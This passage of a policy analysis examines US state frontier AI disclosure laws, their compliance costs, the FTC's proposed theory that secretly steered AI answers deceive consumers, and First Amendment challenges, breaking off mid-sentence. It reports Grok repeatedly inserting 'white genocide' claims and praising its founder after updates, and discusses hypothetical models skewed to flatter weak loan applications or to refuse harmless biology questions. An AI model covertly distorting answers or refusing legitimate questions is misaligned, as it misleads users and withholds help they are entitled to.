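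By August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI rules, though Meta had announced in July that it would not. The sponsors of the RAISE Act pointed to the signatures as proof that developers could follow similar rules in New York (Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*). The signatures do show that the duties are feasible, but they are weaker evidence about the cost, because a company might find the European rules expensive and follow them anyway to keep its European customers.

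A company that has complied with the EU rules can reuse much of that work in California, but its EU documents alone are not enough, because the equivalence clauses in the state laws recognise only federal standards. Brookings also notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, while the EU has them submit the documents privately to regulators. The developer therefore has to prepare a version for publication that it is willing to let competitors see.

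### The cost of differing state rules

Critics often cite the total number of state AI bills as evidence of a costly patchwork. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours a federal framework, warned in March that an AI company could theoretically face 51 different laws regulating the same activity. Nearly every state with an active session in 2026 considered AI legislation, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). In its announcement, CCIA says that inconsistent laws can increase compliance costs but gives no figure.

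Most of these bills have nothing to do with frontier safety. States considered over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 11% of them, according to *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. If those figures are right, SB 53 and the RAISE Act made up about 2% of the year's new AI laws. CCIA's survey also covers chatbots, children's online safety, watermarks and digital replicas of people.

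Some critics of state regulation make the same distinction. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that the patchwork is several separate patchworks, and that the best-known ones concern pricing algorithms and chatbots. A company like OpenAI may well have to comply with dozens of these laws. The combined cost could be substantial, but repealing SB 53 would do almost nothing to reduce it.

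For frontier disclosure alone, developers face three similar statutes, plus Connecticut's much smaller one. They can mostly use the same documents in each state. A company that did all the work from scratch three times, at the highest estimate in the table, would spend about $3.3 million before paying for the Illinois audit. That is 0.7% of revenue for a company at the threshold. The actual cost should be much lower because companies can reuse most of the work.

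The claim that disclosure rules burden developers is stronger as a prediction. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but only Michigan's would require outside evaluation. If ten states passed frontier AI laws with different incident definitions or incompatible audit rules, developers could no longer write one document for all of them.

### Trade secrets and security

A safety framework can contain information useful to competitors or hackers. A description of how a company guards its model weights might help someone steal them, and detailed test results could show which safeguards are weak.

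In their September 2025 letter, CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce focused on the confidential summaries of risk from internal use of models. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them from the Office of Emergency Services. "Without ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the requirements could "unintentionally make us less safe". They also objected to requiring developers to explain their redactions, and thought the law should not require anyone to disclose trade secrets or security information.

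The three groups cited the working group in support, but the passage they quoted makes a weaker claim. It says developers can safely publish general details about risks but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning the people who can fix them. SB 53, with its summaries and redactions, is broadly consistent with that advice. The objection would have been much stronger against the earlier version of the bill, which would have made internal-use assessments public.

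Confidential information could still leak from the state. Once the New York and Illinois duties begin, three state offices will each hold confidential summaries about the most advanced unreleased models, and a thief would need to break into only one. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A secure shared channel would be safer than several improvised ones, but it would also be a more attractive target.

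The burden on developers depends on how much the summaries contain. A developer can describe a risk without including the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards. But a heavily redacted framework is harder for the public to check.

### Slower releases and fewer entrants

Because SB 53 requires no approval or waiting period, it can delay a release only for as long as the company needs to finish its assessments and write them up. OpenAI released two major models between July and September 2026, so the paperwork does not appear to have held it up. But nobody knows how fast it would have moved without the law. The Midas Project also alleges that OpenAI skipped some of what the law requires, and if so, full compliance might have taken longer.

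Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, thinks some delay can be desirable. He argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a company whose competitors skip safety steps will feel pressure to skip them too, and that minimum standards relieve this pressure without harming innovation. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53. The laws as enacted can relieve that pressure only weakly, since they set no minimum level of testing.

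The argument that disclosure rules hurt new entrants usually starts from fixed costs. A report that costs $1 million to prepare is trivial for Google but ruinous for a company with ten employees. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The high price of regulating AI* compares AI rules to the GDPR, the EU privacy law that several studies associate with fewer new apps and a more concentrated market. The comparison doesn't fit the frontier laws well, because the GDPR applies to small businesses as well as large ones, while the frontier laws' revenue test exempts startups from the heaviest duties.

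For a startup that does train a frontier model, writing the basic transparency report would cost far less than the training itself.

Startups had better grounds for complaint about earlier drafts. In *New York's RAISE Act* (January 2026), the law firm Burgher Gray criticised a rule on distillation, a technique in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Any distilled model that cost more than $5 million in computing power would have counted as a frontier model. In the firm's example, a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million this way would have had to follow the whole law. New York removed the rule in March.

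Thresholds can also distort companies' decisions. Brookings reports a worry that companies will keep their models just below 10^26 operations, or structure their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Turning away customers to avoid a compliance bill of around $1 million would make little sense. Staying under the computing threshold is more plausible, because developers are learning to build equally capable models with less computing power. The Center for Data Innovation points out that models with the same abilities could then face different rules.

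The same think tank calls the duties a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Under the revenue test, this burden would fall mostly on large companies with unremarkable models.

The laws could still affect small companies indirectly, because investors and corporate customers may start asking startups for the kind of safety documents that large developers publish. Brookings found that some venture capitalists worried about this cost, while others had come to see good governance as a sign that a startup would last. No study has yet measured whether the frontier laws changed how many companies enter the market.

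### What the maximum penalty measures

In their letter, the trade groups called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose one. Legislators did not add a correction period, but $1 million is the maximum fine.

For the largest developers the ceiling is very low. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The sum is:

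$1 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.00002, or 0.002%

At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

The 0.002% figure measures deterrence, meaning how much a company has to lose by breaking the law. It does not measure the cost of obeying, since a developer that complies pays for staff, tests and lawyers but never pays the fine. The fine can be small even when compliance is expensive. If compliance cost $5 million and the only consequence of a violation were a single $1 million fine, a company that cared only about money would break the law. In practice a developer could face several fines, a lawsuit under other statutes and bad publicity, so the figure understates the deterrent.

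### Who supports mandatory disclosure

The large developers have moved toward accepting disclosure rules, and OpenAI has changed its position the most. In 2023, according to CSIS, it advocated licensing the most powerful models, which would have burdened developers much more than disclosure. A year later it opposed SB 1047.

Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 differ. Constantin describes the company as an opponent, but it was not on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 list of registered opponents. Brookings wrote after the law passed that neither OpenAI nor Google had opposed it, though both wanted federal law to prevent a state-by-state system. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

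| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 while preferring federal rules; supported the Illinois law in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed the EU code by August 2025; proposed a federal framework in June 2026; supported the Illinois law in 2026; asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026 |
| Google | Opposed | Stressed federal preemption after SB 53 passed |
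| Meta | Opposed | Declined to sign the EU code in July 2025 |

Large developers may support disclosure rules even if the rules are burdensome. A company that already publishes a framework gains if its competitors must publish one too, and it may accept a modest law to prevent a stricter one. Anthropic said it wanted "a level playing field". Still, two of the few companies subject to these duties have asked for more, which makes it difficult to argue that the duties are unworkable.

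Investors and trade associations have been more consistently hostile. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the Constitution bars states from unduly burdening interstate commerce. In November 2025, venture capital firms and technology trade groups were lobbying against the RAISE Act (Tech Brew, 2025). The R Street Institute put the act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies.

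Free-market researchers are more divided. AEI published Rinehart's high estimate for the RAISE Act, but its October 2026 survey of the three frontier laws called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (AEI). CCIA asked for amendments to SB 53 in 2025 and was still calling for "a consistent national approach" on December 1, 2026.

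## Do disclosure rules change or bias what models say?

Critics of state AI laws object to their cost and also argue that they make models less truthful, because a company that fears liability in one state may train its model to give the answers that state prefers. The December 2025 order adopted this argument without defining "truthful outputs". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) turned it into a theory of consumer deception.

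The FTC's main example is a Colorado law about discrimination. The theory fits safety disclosure laws much less well, since a developer can publish a document without changing its model's answers. Disclosure laws could still affect answers indirectly, mostly by holding a developer to safeguards it has promised.

### The case that state laws bias models

Chatbot users see an answer but not the training behind it. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reported that the FTC cited a Forbes column on Anthropic research for the claim that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

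Suppose a state makes a developer liable when banks that use its model reject too many loan applicants from a protected group. The developer could reduce its risk by training the model to describe weak applications more favourably. A loan officer who asked for a frank assessment would then get an overly positive one and couldn't tell. The developer would have little reason to disclose the change.

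The effect might reach other states. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argued that companies generally cannot build a separate version of a model for each state, so a strict rule in a large state can become a national one. A bank in Texas could then receive answers shaped by another state's law, even though Texans had no say in it.

Developers can change a model's behaviour on a large scale. In a joint comment to the FTC, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) gave several examples involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. After one update, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. After another, it effusively praised Elon Musk, xAI's founder. The groups oppose the FTC's proposal and used Grok to accuse the administration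 of ignoring a politically friendly company. Their examples still support the FTC's basic worry about hidden steering, although no state law caused Grok's behaviour.

### The FTC's deception theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if what it says, omits or does is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something material, meaning likely to affect that person's decisions. On July 1, 2026, the FTC issued a proposed statement applying this test to AI, on which it voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026).

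The FTC's argument starts with what AI companies tell their customers. In the agency's view, they have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems try to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites advertising, including the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It also argues that because people use AI tools to solve problems, a company that sells one implies that it will try to solve the customer's problem.

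Consumers then rely on these claims. The FTC considers it reasonable for them to expect accurate answers and holds that they should not have to guess that a developer has trained its model to pursue some other goal.

A company may therefore deceive users if it steers its system toward a goal they neither asked for nor would expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". The developer's motive makes no difference. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists three motives that concern the FTC: advancing an ideology, giving in to political or public pressure, and avoiding liability under state law.

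If a company secretly alters its model's answers to comply with a state law, the FTC would not accept the state law as a defence. The FTC also claims that federal law preempts state laws that require such deception, but that is a separate legal question.

The FTC distinguishes steering from hallucinations, which are false statements caused by the technology's limitations. If a legal research tool invents a court case, that error alone is not deception in the FTC's sense, though the company could still break the law by advertising that its tool almost never invents cases. The FTC's theory would apply if the company secretly trained the tool to leave out real cases the company disliked.

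A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do, if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what they expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

The FTC also makes two exceptions in a footnote. A company may refuse to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment" and may limit outputs for cybersecurity.

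The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still appeared in the Federal Register as a proposal at the end of August, a month after the comment period closed, and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, so the agency would still have to prove deception in each case it brought.

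### Where the theory is weak

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports much of the FTC's aim. Sayyed agrees that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed an AI system to pursue goals very different from the ones they expect, but he argues that the FTC has skipped most of the evidence its own rules require.

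The FTC normally treats vague boasts as puffery, which consumers do not take literally. "Meet your thinking partner" is hard to read as a promise about training methods. Sayyed wants the FTC to produce surveys or similar evidence for each company if it believes consumers read such slogans as a promise of neutrality.

He also distinguishes relying on an answer from having beliefs about how the developer trained the model. Someone may accept a chatbot's answers without checking them and still expect the developer to have balanced accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually have several objectives and that consumers often expect this, but it does not explain how to tell an acceptable undisclosed objective from a deceptive one.

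There is also little evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. According to Sayyed, the FTC supported its claim with one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies before it finalises anything.

A more basic objection is that there is no unaltered model to compare a steered one with. A newly trained language model predicts likely text and is not much use as an assistant. Developers train it further, often by having people rate its answers, which involves deciding what a good answer looks like. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that this training is also how developers make models more accurate.

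Many questions have no single best answer. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three models chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. An enforcer could not say which list was worse.

These objections weaken the FTC's broad theory, but not a narrower one that covers only lies about specific facts, such as whether a company's tool uses an applicant's age or which sources it searches. Sayyed would limit the FTC to cases about such facts, which an investigator can check without deciding what the ideal answer would have been.

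### How commenters responded

Groups that usually disagree about AI regulation mostly opposed the FTC's proposal. The R Street Institute, which shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, wanted the agency to focus on state interference with interstate commerce and stay out of what it called "algorithmic speech policing". The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise legal group, urged the FTC in *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) to withdraw the proposal, partly because it conflicted with the administration's policy of encouraging AI innovation.

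Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, were more sympathetic to part of the proposal. They thought it was right to point out free speech problems in state laws, but they questioned whether federal regulators should decide what makes a model accurate.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the FTC to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency could decide that a newspaper had put ideology ahead of accuracy, then demand that it change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. The groups also warned that a later administration could use the same power over AI models' answers about climate science or vaccines.

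Civil rights and consumer groups mostly objected to how the FTC's proposed policy statement treated discrimination. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw it, as did the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, made the same request in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

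Supporters of the proposal included the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) called the proposal "an important step," and FDD wanted the FTC to go further. FDD worries that foreign governments publish large amounts of free propaganda that ends up in models' training data and search results. It asked the FTC to make companies label answers that rely heavily on sources controlled by hostile states. This problem differs from deliberate steering because the developer may not have intended the bias or even known about it.

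### Why Colorado is the example

The FTC objected to Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination mainly because it created liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A hiring test can have a disparate impact even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the FTC as saying that the 2024 law made companies avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, even when the impact came from a customer's foreseeable use. A developer that cannot control its customers might respond by altering outputs for everyone.

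In April 2026 xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the Justice Department intervened in the case. Colorado replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14. This removed the lawsuit's original target, since a court usually has little reason to block a law that has been replaced. Almost seven weeks later, the FTC still made the revised law its central example.

The new law, which applies from January 1, 2027, is narrower. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation describe it as covering technology used to materially influence important decisions about people, in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. It excludes AI systems that developers do not intend for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and the businesses using their systems must notify the people affected.

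When someone sues over discrimination that Colorado already prohibits, the law also divides the fault between the developer and the business that used the system. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract.

The FTC still objects that a developer could be liable for discrimination by its customers. The FTC is right that this gives a developer some reason to adjust a product it sells for hiring, but the law does not require the developer to say anything it believes is false or to hide the adjustment.

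Federal anti-discrimination law creates much the same incentive. The ACLU (2026) pointed to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man sued Workday after applying unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used its screening tools. A federal court in California allowed his disparate impact claims against the company to proceed. If liability for discriminatory results amounts to pressure to deceive, that pressure already exists under federal law.

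### A hiring model, and whether correcting bias lowers accuracy

Much of the disagreement about Colorado is over whether correcting a model for bias makes it less accurate. That depends on what caused the original disparity.

A hypothetical hiring tool selects 200 people from 1,000 job applicants, half men and half women. In the first version of the example, 100 men and 100 women would do the job well, but the tool favours people who apply for many jobs. Men do this more often, but it is unrelated to ability. The developer stops the tool from using the number of jobs people apply for.

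In the second version, the job requires a licence that 150 of the men and 50 of the women hold. The tool selects exactly those 200 people. The developer then forces it to choose equal numbers of men and women.

| Example | Men selected | Women selected | Suitable people among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool favours frequent applicants | 140 | 60 | 140 |
| Developer removes that factor | 100 | 100 | 160 |
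| Tool selects licence holders | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Developer forces equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 150 |

In these invented examples, the same correction, from an unequal selection to an equal one, can raise accuracy from 70% to 80% or lower it from 100% to 75%. A restriction can't improve a selection that is already the best possible by some measure, and may make it worse by that measure, as in the second case. A correction helps when the model's selection was not the best possible, or when the measure was a poor substitute for what the employer cared about.

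The first example resembles a real case that the ACLU cited. A LinkedIn recommendation algorithm favoured male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The second example is less likely to come up in a lawsuit, because discrimination law generally lets an employer keep a requirement that is necessary for the job.

ZwillGen's main example is facial recognition. Early systems were trained mostly on white men's faces and worked less well on everyone else. Developers improved them by broadening the training data and adjusting the systems, so reducing the bias also reduced the errors. The National Consumer Law Center likewise argued that the FTC's view contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems.

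Chatbots are harder to judge than face recognition systems because a correct answer about history is harder to define than a correct face match. Recent research shows that a model can be biased without anyone steering it. FDD cited Waight and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in May 2026 that state control of the media influences language models, and summarised the finding as more favourable coverage for countries that censor their press. A developer that corrected this bias would probably make its model more accurate, even though it would also be steering it.

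Other research partly supports the FTC's concern. Rozado and Tetlock (2026), whom Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quoted, argued that human raters are likely to pass on the prevailing norms and biases of their society, even when they are a representative sample of it. Training a model on human ratings can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it. Neither study measured how much accuracy a chatbot gains or loses when a developer corrects it to comply with a discrimination law, which the FTC would need to know.

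The ACLU argues instead that a hiring decision is conduct, not speech. An employer that rejects women is discriminating whether a manager or a computer ranks the applicants, so banning this does not suppress a truthful statement. The argument is persuasive when the tool only ranks or rejects applicants, but less so when it writes a report for a manager, since the report may contain statements that are true or false.

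Under the FTC's theory, the legality of the adjusted hiring tool would depend on what the vendor told people. A vendor that advertised a ranking based only on predicted performance but secretly forced equal numbers could well be deceiving employers. If the vendor explained the adjustment clearly, the FTC would have little basis for a deception case, although the adjustment might still raise problems under discrimination law.

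### Publishing a biological weapons test

Suppose a developer asks two groups of people with basic scientific training to plan the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. The group with access to a new model completes 50% of the steps correctly, while the group with access only to the internet completes 30%. The developer summarises this result in its transparency report, as SB 53 requires of a large frontier developer.

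Publishing the report does not change the model, so the same system answers questions before and after publication. The December 2025 order's first test, which covers laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs", therefore does not apply to the duty to publish.

The FTC's theory does not apply either, because there is no hidden objective. The report gives customers more accurate expectations. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as Section 5 bans deceptive practices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that transparency rules in general require companies to provide additional accurate information, not to deceive anyone.

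The developer may have a good reason to change the model after seeing the test result. But it learned the result before it published anything, and SB 53 did not require that particular test.

### When a published promise becomes binding

SB 53 could affect a model's answers most directly by requiring the developer to follow its published framework. Suppose a developer has promised to add stronger refusals to any model that raises people's test scores by more than 15 percentage points. If its new model raises them by 20, the developer must add the refusals or risk a penalty. The model might then refuse to tell a biology student how a particular virus enters human cells, although the question is harmless and an accurate answer exists.

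SB 53 gives the developer a legal reason to change what the model tells the student, so to that extent it regulates the model's output as well as the developer's disclosures. Illinois's audits will strengthen that reason from 2028.

The effect is limited because the state did not write the promise or choose the 15-point threshold, and the developer can change both if it publishes the new framework with a justification. Developers were also adding such safeguards before the law required them to keep such promises. Anthropic added its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53. So the law can account only for refusals that a developer would otherwise have dropped.

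A refusal is also easier to notice than a distorted answer. The student knows that the model has not answered and can look elsewhere, whereas the loan officer in the earlier example received a misleading assessment and had no reason to doubt it. A safeguard would come closer to the FTC's concern if it made the model give a deliberately vague or incorrect answer while appearing to help. SB 53 does not require developers to design their safeguards that way.

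The FTC's exceptions would protect some safety refusals but perhaps not all. Limits on hacking fall under the cybersecurity exception. Instructions that knowingly help someone carry out an attack may be unprotected speech, but much of the biology that a cautious model refuses to discuss appears in textbooks and is plainly lawful to publish. The student's question probably falls outside the exceptions.

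Sayyed thinks this exposes an inconsistency. An undisclosed safety refusal steers users away from their goal in the same formal sense as an answer that reflects an undisclosed commitment to equity. If consumers expect safety refusals but not equity commitments, the FTC should produce evidence of that. Otherwise its theory could cover ordinary safety training, including training that no state requires.

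A developer worried about this could simply have the model tell users that it limits answers about dangerous biology. That notice would be much more prominent than a framework on the company's website, which few customers will read.

### Public pressure after publication

Publicity from disclosure could also change models' answers. A newspaper might report the biological weapons result, politicians might criticise the company, and the company might respond by making its model refuse more questions. The FTC would be suspicious of such a change if the company didn't disclose it, because the FTC's examples of steering include changes made under public pressure.

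The pressure could also work the other way. If a system card showed that a model refused many harmless medical questions, customers might demand fewer refusals. SB 53 gives the public relatively little material for either kind of pressure, because it requires only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and the reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

Not every such reaction counts as bias caused by the law. The company could ignore the criticism without violating SB 53. Outside researchers can also test a public model and announce embarrassing results without any disclosure law, and companies may respond in the same way. If possible public criticism were enough to make a disclosure rule an output rule, almost any requirement to publish information about a product would count as one.

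Federal officials can create this pressure too. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the FTC's own proposal could lead developers to alter their models, even if it never became binding, because investigations are expensive and the standard is vague. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw". A cautious company might therefore change answers it believes are accurate just to avoid attention.

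Researchers could measure the effect of SB 53 by asking successive models the same harmless questions about biology and computer security. If covered developers' models refused more often after January 2026, and the increase was larger than for similar developers the law doesn't cover, disclosure might be part of the reason. No such study appears to exist, and the law's influence would be hard to isolate because models became much more capable during 2026 and developers had their own reasons to add safeguards.

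The California government's November recommendations could affect models' answers more directly. If the state set baseline safety standards, a developer might have to change a model to meet them. The argument about truthful outputs would then be stronger against those standards than against a duty to publish.

### The FTC's remedy is disclosure

The FTC proposes that a company accused of hidden steering can fix the problem by making its objectives clear enough, without retraining its model. The FTC's theory is therefore a poor reason to oppose disclosure rules in general, since it implies that a company that reveals more about its model is less likely to deceive anyone.

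It also weakens the argument against Colorado. As Sayyed points out, a company could comply with both governments by adjusting its hiring model to meet state law and telling employers about the adjustment. Arnold & Porter also wrote that transparency and anti-discrimination laws could arguably coexist with truthful disclosures. The firm noted a possible reply, which is that state laws make undisclosed distortion more likely because some changes are hard to explain fully to users.

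The FTC and the states want different information. A frontier AI framework covers catastrophic risk, not how a model handles questions about immigration or racism. The FTC wants users to see a clear notice of any unexpected objective, probably while they are using the product. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still mislead customers about its chatbot's political slant.

Other federal policy also relies on disclosure. A July 2025 executive order on government purchases of AI lets vendors comply by revealing a model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives it before a conversation begins. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation favour factual disclosures of this kind and suggest that a law might require them. They cited a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some level of transparency about system prompts.

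They distinguish disclosing a system prompt from making a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. The prompt's wording is an existing fact, while the announcement would require the company to accept a contested description of its own values. SB 53 mostly requires factual disclosures, such as which tests a developer ran and their results, but it also requires a developer to explain how it judges whether a risk is catastrophic.

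## Does required safety disclosure violate the First Amendment?

SB 53 requires developers to publish facts, such as which tests they ran, and judgments, such as how they decide whether a risk is catastrophic. Courts treat the two very differently. On November 9, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, but held that the state probably could not require companies to assess the risks climate change poses to their business.

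Nobody appears to have sued over a frontier safety disclosure law as of early December 2026, so cases about other kinds of disclosure are the best guide to how SB 53 would fare in court. Based on those cases, requiring a developer to disclose basic facts about a model seems fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, but requiring it to give an account of catastrophic risk seems much more vulnerable.

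### Compelled speech and the level of scrutiny

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force pupils to salute the flag. The protection also covers companies, and it sometimes applies even when the required speech is purely factual. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The figures were true, but the Court treated charitable appeals as fully protected speech and noted that the state could publish the figures itself.

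If every compelled statement of fact received that much protection, governments could hardly require food labels, so courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech.

| Test | Speech it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
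| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech, including opinions | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and no less restrictive measure would work |

The test a court applies usually decides the case. Under strict scrutiny, the state must rule out less restrictive alternatives, and a judge can nearly always think of one, such as a voluntary scheme or a government website. Under *Zauderer*, the state normally needs only a sensible reason. Only intermediate scrutiny leaves the result open, and under it the state must produce evidence.

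Much therefore depends on whether a safety disclosure is commercial speech. Advertisements clearly qualify because they propose a sale. Courts have also treated some factual statements outside advertising as commercial speech, but they disagree about how far the category extends, and a safety report on a company's website is a borderline case.

### *Zauderer* and *NIFLA*

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a dispute over a lawyer's newspaper advertisement. Philip Zauderer offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial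 information" about the terms of his service, and that customers benefit from having it.

The Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a telephone number. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. Although this was a fact about the centres themselves, the Court found the requirement too burdensome, since a two-word billboard could have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. It also found that the state had not shown that the harm it sought to prevent was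 real.

The Court in *NIFLA* also said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit relied on that distinction in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) when it upheld a city's requirement that shops tell mobile phone buyers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure. It reasoned that a factual statement does not become controversial merely because it relates to a controversial issue.

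### Reports on content moderation and risks to children

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting laws for the technology industry. One, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, how they moderated each, and how many posts they had flagged. The state would publish the reports. X Corp., owner of the social network X, sued, but the trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

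The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The reports made a company take a position on what counts as hate speech, a politically disputed question. They did not advertise anything or simply repeat terms the company already offered its users. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail. The requirement to report figures on flagged posts would probably fail too, because a company must decide what hate speech is before it can count any.

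But the court distinguished a company's existing policies, which may be commercial speech, from its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. It suggested that California could inform consumers by having companies disclose whether they moderated certain content, without making them define the categories. California later agreed in a settlement to stop enforcing the blocked provisions.

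*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. Before launching an online service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether its design could harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and write a plan to reduce the risk. Officials could demand the assessment but had to keep it confidential. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that the assessment requirement made businesses act as censors.

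The Ninth Circuit largely agreed. A business would have to give the state its opinion on which content was harmful to children, and then do something about that content. Keeping the opinion confidential did not change the result, because the First Amendment can apply even when a company must speak only to the government. The court added that a law requiring businesses to measure and report some other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Defenders of SB 53 would rely heavily on that remark, although the court did not need it to decide the case.

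### The climate disclosure ruling

California's climate laws are the closest match for SB 53's mix of facts and forecasts. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 253, which requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates of how many companies each law covers: about 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261.

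The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. In its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025), the Chamber argued that the laws did not regulate commercial speech at all and that *Zauderer* could not cover emissions reports because they did not concern a product or service on offer. The trial judge had disagreed. According to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, he found the emissions disclosures "purely factual and uncontroversial" and thought the risk reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold without giving reasons.

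The reasons came a year later, and they differed for each kind of report:

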